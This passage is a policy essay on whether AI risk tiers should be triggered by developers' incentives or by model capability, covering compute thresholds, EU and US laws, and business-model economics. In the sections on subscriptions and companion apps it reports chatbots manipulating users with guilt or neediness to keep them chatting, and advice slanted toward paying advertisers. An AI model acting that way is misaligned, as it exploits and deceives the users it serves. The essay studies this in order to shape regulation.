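# Should AI Risk Tiers Depend on the Developer's Incentives or on What the System Can Do?

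## What risk tiers are and what places a developer in one

Risk tiers are categories that laws and company policies use to sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the firms that build them, by how dangerous they look. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may use methods similar to a spam filter's, but it can do more harm because it can keep someone from getting a job. Higher tiers carry heavier duties. In a low tier, a developer may have only the legal duties that apply to any business. In a high tier, it may have to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report accidents, or keep the product off the market.

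Every risk-tier scheme needs a criterion for assigning developers to tiers. Most schemes now in force use what the system can do, what people use it for, or the size of its developer. Some writers on AI policy think these are the wrong criteria. They argue that a developer's incentives, meaning what it gains or loses by acting one way rather than another, predict harm better than its models' abilities do, especially where advertisers rather than users pay for the product. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what a regulator can measure. Measurement is already difficult under existing rules.

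### Tiers, triggers and proxies

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define a tier as a category of expected harm with its own precautions, fixed in advance. Expected harm combines a harm's likelihood and severity. In their example, a system might be acceptable with an 85% chance of causing some fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of causing serious harm, but unacceptable if those chances were 95% and 5%. Setting tiers and precautions in advance commits a firm to a response before it has a finished product to defend. Many leading AI companies have written tiers of this kind into the safety frameworks they promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

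A trigger is the fact that puts a system or firm into a tier. Ideally the trigger would be expected harm, but nobody can measure that directly in a new model. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates may be feasible for cyberattacks, which are frequent, reported, and likely to do minor damage before they do major damage. For loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of its designers or users, the possible outcomes vary so much that even their severity is hard to estimate. A law must also let a firm know whether it is covered, preferably before the firm spends money on development. So lawmakers use a proxy, something they can measure that stands in for the risk.

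The most common proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that compute is a proxy for a proxy, because it stands in for what a model can do, which in turn stands in for the harm the model might cause. Rules based on such indirect measures drift easily from their purpose, partly because firms begin to manage the number once it has legal consequences.

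A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases without the risk the rule was written for, or under-inclusive, missing cases that carry it. In the 1990s, United States export restrictions on "supercomputers", defined by processing speed, became over-inclusive. Ordinary commercial machines soon became so fast that the government had to keep raising the threshold to spare its own computer industry. A threshold based on computing power can also be under-inclusive. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outdid many larger ones at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed.

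Some error of both kinds is unavoidable. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is set at a single point. American law supervises banks more closely once they have $250 billion in assets, but a bank with $249 billion is not necessarily safe. A trigger should be judged by how large its errors are and whether they grow.

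### The triggers now in law

The European Union's AI Act uses two different triggers. For AI systems in general, the trigger is how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four tiers. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, generating sexual images of people without their consent. The second covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. The third carries transparency duties, and the fourth, which covers everything else, is unregulated. One model can therefore be in several tiers at once. A language model is in the lowest tier when it helps someone write a poem and in the high-risk tier when it is part of software that filters job applicants.

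Most of the high-risk tier's duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards that firms would have followed were not ready.

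Sorting by use doesn't work for a model that people can use for almost anything, and during the negotiations the Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter that sorts such general-purpose models by capability. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the tier for "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It then weighs criteria that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the model's reach, for instance whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it.

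The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The United States has no federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, but it is no longer in force. California and New York have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", firms that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, have the heaviest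 duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The revenue test counts how much money a developer takes in, whether it comes from advertisers, subscribers or hospitals, so it does not measure commercial motive. It exists to spare small firms the paperwork. Some newer measures, such as laws on companion chatbots and the European Commission's work on a Digital Fairness Act, come closer to addressing how a product makes money from its users, but none of the general frontier-AI thresholds does.

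### What training compute gets wrong

Lawmakers had decent reasons to settle on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI models, notes that models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The companies that run the data centres may be able to check the figure. Few other measures of an AI model have all three properties.

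A fixed compute threshold comes to mean something different each year as hardware gets cheaper and training methods more efficient. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. This guarded against under-inclusion by covering efficient small models. After industry objections, the final version dropped the alternative and covered models above 10^26 operations *and* costing more than $100 million to train. This guarded against over-inclusion, since models would fall outside the law as training got cheaper. Each version gave up the protection that the other offered. SB 53 also narrows its top tier by adding a condition, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that meet a revenue test.

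Europe's lower threshold is the one under pressure to change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so and the Act gives it the power.

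Whether so many models in the top tier amounts to over-inclusion depends, I should have thought, on what the tier is for.

If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise as models improve so that the number covered stays small. A law meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should cover a growing number, because a model does not become harmless when a better one appears.

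Regulators can respond to more efficient training by lowering the compute threshold. Adjusting for capability that comes from computation after training is harder. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, reason at length before answering, and they do better the more computation they use at that stage, called inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the main threshold regimes counts inference. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. The second model would fall below the European threshold and far below the American ones.

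A computation threshold also requires rules about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that crashed and had to restart. They also ask what happens when a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. SB 53 settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The other questions are open to argument, and states may answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

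Outsiders often cannot check how much compute was used to train a model. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 operations from lesser-known laboratories, it searched for benchmark scores as good as those of models already known to exceed that threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it infers compute from ability, whereas the law uses compute to infer ability.

### Four kinds of threshold

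Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for California's governor, who asked for advice the month he vetoed SB 1047. They group possible thresholds into four kinds and pair each with a precedent from another field.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
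| Cost | Compute cost of developing the model | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

They generally advise matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A law meant to shelter start-ups can use headcount or revenue, and one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities can use test results. They are wary of generic developer thresholds, since a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. To them, test results and observed impact seem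 the most promising triggers for safety rules, though it is unclear which tests to trust, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know who uses it.

They also ask three practical questions about any threshold: when the quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters in practice. Under an earlier New York rule on AI, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

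Headcount, training cost, test scores and user numbers describe how big a developer is, what its model can do and how far the model has spread, but none of them measures the developer's incentives. User numbers perhaps come closest, since a firm that sells advertising wants a large audience, but so does a firm that sells subscriptions. A lawmaker who wanted to restrain firms that profit when their product works against its users would need a fifth kind of threshold to follow the advice to match the threshold to the purpose.

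### Regulating the firm and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover developers rather than models. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave the duties open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

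They accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that spending is a steadier proxy than compute. The handful of firms at the frontier changes slowly, and a legislator with no technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training method. The approach also covers dangers that no description of a model would, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or a saboteur on the staff. They compare the choice with how American law treats drugs and banks. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs product by product. A failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. They see AI services as more like banking because developers run and alter them continuously.

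They argue against replacing the proxies with dangerous capability itself as the trigger. When they wrote in 2025, experts disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them, and such properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Their most interesting objection is that the trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. If legal duties begin when a firm discovers that its model can, say, help to build a weapon, then a firm that never looks has no duties. The public depends on these same firms for most of what it knows about the risks, so the rule would deprive it of evidence it needs.

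This worry is serious where the developer runs the tests and decides which to run. It is weaker if the law requires every firm above a certain size to test, or if an outside body does the testing. Bommasani and colleagues see it as an advantage of test results that outsiders can sometimes reproduce them. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow for a cautiously drafted trigger where a system clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. The objection is a reason not to make capability the *only* way into a tier, but firms placed in a tier for some other reason could still be required to run capability tests.

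A company might evade a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, although courts and regulators have long experience with that tactic in banking and labour law, and it would be easy to notice among so few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that under-inclusion is the more troubling problem. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, the trigger will miss the small laboratories that build them, and they admit they have no very good answer. Their trigger meets only half of the Californian objection to developer thresholds. It counts only spending on AI research, so it leaves out the large manufacturer that is merely trying the technology, but it would also leave out an inexpensive and capable newcomer.

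SB 53, which California enacted a few months after their paper, comes close to a mixed design they mention as a possible intermediate step. The compute used to train a model determines whether the law covers its developer, the developer's revenue determines how demanding its duties are, and several duties apply to the whole firm.

An entity-based rule applies to the company rather than the machine, but it doesn't depend on the company's motives. The sample statute refers to a firm's plans and aims, but only those about what it is building and how much it will spend, which don't reveal its intent towards its users or its incentives. A firm that spends $1.1 billion a year on research and licenses its model to hospitals would fall under the statute, and so would a firm with the same budget that gives its chatbot away and sells advertisers access to its users. Both would have the same duties.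 If the advertising firm cut its research spending to $900 million for two years running, it would leave the tier, although its incentive to keep users online would be unchanged.

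## Intent, incentive and business model are different things

People who object to giving those two firms the same duties tend to say the advertising firm has worse motives. "Motives" could mean several things, and a regulator would have to look for each in a different place. A manager's wish to keep teenagers online might appear in an email. The money the company earns when they stay appears in its accounts, and its legal duty to consider anyone besides its shareholders depends on its charter. Any of these can be present without the others, so a rule that targets one may miss the rest.

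### Four definitions

Intent is what a developer is trying to bring about. If a team trains a chatbot to plead with people who say goodbye so that sessions last longer, the team intends the pleading. If the team only trains the chatbot to be warm and the pleading is a side effect, nobody intended it, though a lonely user may find it just as hard to leave. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a roughly similar side effect, in which an update made the model too agreeable and the company withdrew it.

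A company's intent is harder to pin down than a person's because its employees disagree. In *Asking the right questions*, an essay in the newsletter Elicitation, a former Meta employee now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, describes arguing against systems that were going to cause harm and then watching them ship.

An incentive is what a developer stands to gain or lose by acting one way rather than another, whether or not the developer acts on it. A company has an incentive to lengthen conversations if longer ones leave it better off than shorter ones. The gain is often money, but it can also be market share or a smaller risk of lawsuits. One way to tell an incentive from an intent is to imagine replacing the managers. Their successors might have different intentions but would face the same incentives.

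A business model is how a developer earns its money. Software firms used to charge a flat price per user because serving one more user cost them almost nothing. AI changed this, according to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of pricing pages, because the computation for each answer costs money. Developers may now charge by subscription, by usage or by result, or earn money from advertisers. The business model is probably the easiest of the four facts to observe, but it is not always public. In the study, 23 of the 52 AI companies published no prices.

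A developer's corporate form, meaning its legal type, determines who controls it and what the people running it owe to others. A non-profit may charge for its work but has no shareholders to receive the surplus. In an ordinary company, directors must try to maximise long-term value for shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

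That balancing duty is hard to enforce. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue on that ground. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 case about MPower Financing, a student lender whose directors had approved a rescue that raised two creditors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court held that the directors did not have to seek the highest price for shareholders, and that Delaware law protects decisions by informed and disinterested directors unless no sensible person would approve them. The public benefit form therefore gives directors more freedom to forgo profit, but outsiders have little power to make them do so.

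### Changing one at a time

Developers with the same business model and the same incentive can have different intents. Two founders might run identical free chatbots with identical advertising contracts. One adds reminders to take a break and accepts the lost revenue, while the other leaves them out. Both would earn more without the reminders, so their incentive is the same.

An incentive can also change while the business model stays the same. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that decides for each question whether to show a non-paying user an advert. An advert brings in money now but makes the user more likely to leave. Under the model's assumptions, when rival chatbots improve, users have better alternatives, so the developer does better by showing fewer adverts, even though its sources of income have not changed.

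Different business models can create the same incentive. A developer that charges users 5 cents per conversation and one that earns 5 cents per conversation from advertisers both gain from each additional conversation, though users who pay can see their bill growing.

A company's legal form can also change without a change in its business model. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which meant an annual outside assessment of its effect on society, The Decoder reported. It gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. This removed a legal commitment but did not change what an answer from its chatbot, Grok, cost to produce or who paid for it. Companies with the same legal form can also have different business models. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation overseen by a non-profit, as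 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) explains. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its chatbot, Claude, carries no adverts, while ChatGPT does.

### Do subscriptions align a firm with its users?

Many people think a subscription gives a developer good incentives. An opinion column in The Japan Times (2025) called the model healthy for users' wellbeing. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) reasons that every prompt uses computation that the company pays for, so a subscription company's ideal customer gets the most value from the least use.

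Suppose a chatbot costs its developer 2 cents per conversation. One version charges users $20 a month, and the other is free but earns 5 cents in advertising per conversation. A typical user has 400 conversations a month, so with either version the developer takes in $20 a month from that user, spends $8 and keeps $12.

Now a redesign leads each user to have 100 extra conversations a month, which cost $2 to run. The flat-fee developer receives no extra revenue and loses $2, while the advertising developer receives $5 and gains $3. So far, Goutbeek's claim holds in this example.

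Suppose, though, that the redesign cuts the share of users who leave each month from 10% to 5% by making people emotionally attached to the chatbot. If the chance of leaving is the same every month, the average stay is 1 divided by that chance, so it doubles from 10 months to 20.

| Conversations a month | Average stay | Profit per user, flat fee | Profit per user, advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
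| 400 | 10 months | $120 | $120 |
| 500 | 10 months | $100 | $150 |
| 500 | 20 months | $200 | $300 |
| 400 | 20 months | $240 | $240 |

The flat-fee developer now profits from attachment as well. The extra conversations cost it $2 a month, but the customer keeps paying for another ten months. Its most profitable customer, in the last row, stays just as long and talks less. That customer may stay because the product is useful, because they are emotionally dependent on it, or because the cancel button is hard to find.

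With these numbers, attachment raises the developer's profit whenever the developer keeps more than $4 a month per subscriber before the extra use. If it kept only $3, its profit per subscriber would fall from $30 to $20. A developer that loses money on its subscribers every month loses more by keeping them longer. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). A developer can respond by capping use, which protects the margin and so makes long-staying customers profitable again. The pricing study found one company, Gamma, that moved from a flat fee to a subscription with a quota.

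*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots used guilt or neediness to stop people leaving. These tactics lengthened conversations but also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that companies that depend on engagement should reconsider using them. If the redesign annoyed people and raised monthly departures to 12.5%, the average stay would fall to 8 months. The flat-fee developer's profit per user would drop from $120 to $80, while the advertising developer would still make $120 because the extra conversations would make up for the shorter stay. A subscription thus gives a firm a stronger reason to avoid tactics that users resent, but it can still reward dependence that they don't mind.

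Firms funded by advertising also have reason for restraint. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 rounds and found that showing adverts every time brought in more money at first but left fewer active users and subscribers. However, the restraint in their model applies only to the number of adverts. Users build up "experience" from advert-free answers, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The equations would be the same whether that experience came from good advice or from attachment.

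Companies' own statements about subscriptions have the same ambiguity. OpenAI wrote that its goals matched its users' because people who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe long term, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. But return visits also rise with dependence. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude has no adverts, says that frequent return visits don't always mean people are being helped. It attributes the pressure to increase those visits to advertising, but the table suggests that a company that relies on subscriptions faces some of the same pressure.

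### Hard cases

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are the obvious place to look for subscription firms that profit from attachment. De Freitas and colleagues tested six of them by having a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times per app. They then counted the replies that used manipulation to keep the user from leaving. These made up 59% of replies at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie and 13.5% at Chai, all of which carried adverts. The shares were 31% at Replika and 26.5% at Character.ai, which had no adverts but sold premium features. Five apps are too few to say much about the effect of advertising, but they show that a ban on adverts would not have removed the behaviour.

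Replika also complicates Goutbeek's own account. He argues that attachment can tie customers to an AI product as friends tie them to a social network. In one of his examples, Replika removed its erotic role-play, and its users' grief led the company to reverse the decision. He uses the case to explain the dangers of advertising, but it applies just as well to a firm paid by its users.

The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation, is designed for mental wellness, and had neither adverts nor premium add-ons. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the result to the design's purpose. It could equally come from the business model or the corporate form, since Flourish differs from the other apps in all three respects.

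A university lab that publishes its model raises a different difficulty, because the lab and the companies that use the model may earn their money in different ways. In July 2026 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) describes as one of the largest fully open language models. Its makers earn nothing when people download and use it, and their other incentives, such as reputation and future grants, do not reward long conversations. But the licence described on EPFL's *Apertus* page allows commercial use, so a company could build an advertising-funded companion on the model. The definitions therefore have to apply separately to whoever trains a model and whoever offers it to the public. The model's abilities, by contrast, pass to everyone who uses it.

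Apertus is also close to the case of a state-funded lab. Third-party payment, such as advertising, is money from someone other than the user that depends on what the user sees or does. A fixed government grant doesn't qualify, because it stays the same however long citizens chat. It would qualify if a ministry renewed it only when monthly user numbers rose, and the lab would then have a reason to pursue engagement even without customers. If renewal depended on flattering answers about the government, the ministry would be in roughly the position of an advertiser. The Elicitation essay makes a related point about private firms, which may lose their independence when too much of their income comes from government contracts.

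Business model and incentive need to be judged product by product, even where the duties fall on the firm, because some firms have several business models. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and with it the social network X. Fortune (2026) reported from the company's prospectus that it now also rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, compared with the $3.2 billion that X and xAI together took in during 2025, according to Social Media Today. Advertising would look minor if measured by its share of the whole firm's revenue, but the same prospectus sets out a plan to raise X's revenue through more engagement, more paying subscribers and more advertising per user. Renting out computing capacity may give the firm a reputation with business customers to protect, but it does not make adverts on X less profitable, so the basic incentive there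 remains.

The hardest case is a founder with political aims and no need for profit, and Musk comes close. Goutbeek writes that Musk trained Grok to match his political views. Semafor reports that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 after brands left, and Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the AI division's 2025 loss at $6.4 billion and Musk's share of the votes at 85.1%. Shareholders could hardly remove him over these losses, and the satellite business brings in most of the company's revenue. He isn't indifferent to money, as the plans for X show, but he can act against the commercial incentive for longer than most executives could.

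Whether such a founder has an incentive to slant the chatbot depends on what counts as an incentive. If every goal a person holds counts, the founder has one, but "incentive" then means the same as "intent" and a regulator has to determine what the founder intends. If only outside rewards and penalties count, the founder has little incentive to slant the chatbot and may lose money by doing so, yet does it anyway. The narrower meaning is more useful because it keeps incentive and intent separate, but a rule based on it will not cover someone who does harm at his own expense.

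### Replacing capability or adding to it

People who want incentives to count in risk tiers may want them to replace capability as the trigger, so that a developer's tier depends on how it stands to gain from its users, whatever its model can do. Or they may want to keep the capability trigger and add one for incentives.

Two hypothetical developers show the difference. A university lab trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and releases it for free. A small company builds a companion app on a weak model and sells adverts. If risk tiers depended on incentives instead of capability, the companion app would move into the strict tier and the lab's model would move out of it.

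If a law adds incentives to a capability test, the outcome depends on whether "or" or "and" joins them, as it did in the two drafts of SB 1047. A developer with only a dangerous model or only a harmful incentive is in a strict tier under "or" but not under "and". Adding incentives with "and" therefore makes the law narrower than a plain capability rule, perhaps without the drafter intending it.

An "or" rule need not impose the same duties on both developers. The lab could have capability duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, and the app's developer could have conduct duties, such as limits on manipulation. Goutbeek would add restrictions on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support and keep the AI Act's compute threshold for powerful models.

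Incentives could replace capability as the basis for risk tiers, or they could be added as a second test, with either test enough to trigger stricter rules. Much of the disagreement about incentives comes from answering one proposal with an objection to the other. A non-profit could publish a dangerous model, which is a serious objection to replacing capability but not to adding a second test. Evidence that advertising-funded chatbots manipulate their users would support extra duties for them, but it would not show that anyone should stop testing models for their ability to help build weapons.

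## The argument for tiers based on incentives

Nobody seems to have published a complete scheme that sorts AI developers into tiers by their incentives. Anyone arguing for one has to put the case together from writers who were proposing something else. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. Much of the harm that AI does comes from developers doing what earns them money.
2. People can know a developer's incentives before they can know what its technology will be able to do.
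3. A regulator can observe those incentives.
4. Duties tied to incentives would fall on the right firms and change how they behave.

If all four premises hold, incentives should count towards a developer's tier. The first premise covers much of the harm but not all of it, so the argument supports adding an incentive-based trigger to the capability test but not dropping that test.

The first two premises come mainly from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and his co-authors. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly 2024) starts from David Collingridge's claim that people cannot reliably predict the risks of a new technology. O'Reilly accepts this for most risks, but not for those that arise when the most profitable way to use a model differs from the way society would want the company to use it. He argues that this gap is visible in advance and that regulators who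 study only what models can do will miss it. His main example is Amazon, where his team found that paid placements drew clicks away from better products.

Goutbeek applies similar reasoning to chatbots and concludes that rules should target the incentives behind a product's design. Neither he nor O'Reilly proposes tiers. O'Reilly wants companies to disclose how they make money from their algorithms and wants technical standards that let users move between services. Goutbeek's proposals include a duty of care that would apply to chatbots when people use them for emotional support. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to a full scheme based on the developer, but their scheme would apply according to how much the developer spends.

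### Where the harm comes from

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, illustrates the first premise with an example. Someone planning a holiday asks an AI agent for advice, and it recommends a hotel chain. If the developer earns a fee for every mention of that chain, the traveller has no way to know whether the advice is honest. The model's abilities could be the same with or without the fee. Goutbeek makes a related point about chatbots that flatter people or pretend to be human. Developers could train them not to, so he treats these features as choices that money influences.

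One objection is that developers' incentives don't explain the gravest harms. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer earns nothing from the attack and may lose a good deal. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) offers a partial answer. It argues that developers' choices about AI video generators predictably shape how people misuse them, and that developers and the sites that distribute models have commercial reasons to release models as quickly as possible. On this view, commercial incentives help explain the harm even when an outsider causes it.

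This is true, but it doesn't help sort firms into tiers, because nearly every commercial developer gains by releasing early, whether it sells subscriptions, adverts or business contracts. It also doesn't account for a university lab that gives away a dangerous model, since the lab has no sales to hurry for. The first premise is therefore most plausible for harm that a developer does to its own users, such as slanted advice, manipulation, emotional dependence and misuse of what they confide.

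### What people can know in advance

Collingridge also argued that while a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what to change. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. If incentives give an earlier warning than capabilities do, governments can act while change is still easy. Goutbeek thinks chatbots are at that stage now, because no large company yet earns money from hiding paid messages inside answers, so none would fight hard to keep the practice.

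Forecasts based on incentives have a fairly good record. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, predicted that commercial incentives would shape what AI systems show people, as advertising had shaped web search and social media. OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT eight months later. According to Simon, in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, anyone could have predicted this, because the costs were huge, investors were impatient and most users did not pay.

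In three cases, a firm's costs and opportunities predicted its behaviour better than its leaders' earlier statements did. Simon recalls an early paper in which Google's founders wrote that advertising-funded search engines would be biased towards advertisers. Google now gets most of its revenue from adverts. Simon also recalls that Reed Hastings of Netflix called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, yet adverts brought Netflix more than $1.5 billion in 2025. Schneier and his co-author point out that Sam Altman once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling".

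These predictions came true, but it is easy to pick out successful ones afterwards. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with adverts in 2024 and has since retreated from them. Predicting that a company will sell adverts is also different from predicting harm. Simon describes a scale from banners to product placement that nobody could notice, such as a particular brand of coffee machine in a picture of a kitchen. OpenAI's adverts, which sit in labelled boxes below the answer, are at the harmless end, and we can't tell from its incentives alone how far it will move.

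One of O'Reilly's examples further weakens the premise. He quotes Einstein saying, ten years before Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, that there was no sign nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. This shows how badly experts forecast capabilities. But someone who carefully studied who paid for physics in the early 1930s would not have predicted the reactor or the bomb either, and the danger came from what fission could do.

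O'Reilly can reply that he claimed to foresee only one class of risk. That seems right to me, but it limits the premise. Incentives give early warning of how a company may come to treat its users, but almost none of what a stranger could do with its next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan share his doubts about predicting dangerous abilities, but they think early regulation should mainly gather evidence, so that governments notice such abilities when they appear.

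### What a regulator can see

Users can see whether a chatbot carries labelled adverts, but O'Reilly wants companies to report more, including their "ad load", roughly how much advertising they show. He thinks a duty to publish such figures might have stopped Facebook from exploiting its users' privacy as much as it did.

Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, gives the best reason for doubt in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Belli explains that outside researchers can study a social network by collecting the public posts its algorithm promotes, but only the user and the company see a chatbot's conversation. Auditors therefore have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and difficult. Wu and Bao add that AI answers change from person to person and carry no clear sign of where their content came from.

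These obstacles make it hard to see what an incentive does, but a regulator can often still see the incentive itself. For example, it may know that a developer earns money when users buy certain products, even if it can't tell whether the chatbot steers lonely people towards them. If anything, this difficulty strengthens the argument, because a trigger that doesn't require proof of harm is more useful where harm is hard to detect.

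A regulator can see a company's business model, but that is only a rough guide to its incentives. Whether a flat-fee chatbot profits from attachment depends on its margin per subscriber and how many subscribers cancel, as the earlier example showed, and those numbers are in the company's internal accounts. Companies have also restricted access to data that they once gave freely. Belli lists Facebook's suspension of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts in 2021, Twitter's decision to charge academics for data in 2023, and Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to platform data. A regulator would need similar legal powers to see incentives in detail.

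### Whether the duties would work

The fourth premise has two parts, and the first is that the duties would fall on the right firms. Suppose there are ten chatbots funded by adverts and ten funded by subscriptions, and that six of the first group and three of the second manipulate their users. A tier for advertising-funded chatbots would catch six of the nine offenders, miss the other three, and burden four innocent firms. A regulator who picked ten chatbots at random would catch 4.5 offenders on average. If only four of the advertising-funded chatbots were manipulative, the tier would catch four of seven offenders, and random picking would catch 3.5 on average. The tier would then do little better than chance, although advertising would still be the riskier business model.

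The other part of the argument is that duties would change behaviour. A sceptic could say that a duty leaves the incentive unchanged, so the firm will do as little as it can. Goutbeek himself gives evidence for this. The Digital Services Act plainly covers social networks, yet addictive designs persist, partly because regulators must prove in court that a design creates a systemic risk and that the company's remedy is inadequate.

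Goutbeek's answer is to choose measures that change what is profitable. Since 1997 the European New Car Assessment Programme, a non-profit with no power to punish anyone, has crash-tested cars and published star ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star, people stopped buying it and the manufacturer stopped making it. Carmakers that had resisted the programme later paid to have their own cars tested. Goutbeek would like a similar body to rate AI companions.

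Car safety ratings are a good precedent, but a car buyer pays for the car and may be inside it when it crashes. Someone who uses a free chatbot has less reason to look up its rating, and the advertisers who fund it have even less. A rating would change the developer's incentive only if enough users or advertisers left because of it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* identifies another problem with voluntary measures. When most developers disclose little, those that disclose more attract the criticism, which discourages all of them from disclosing.

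### Who pays for free access

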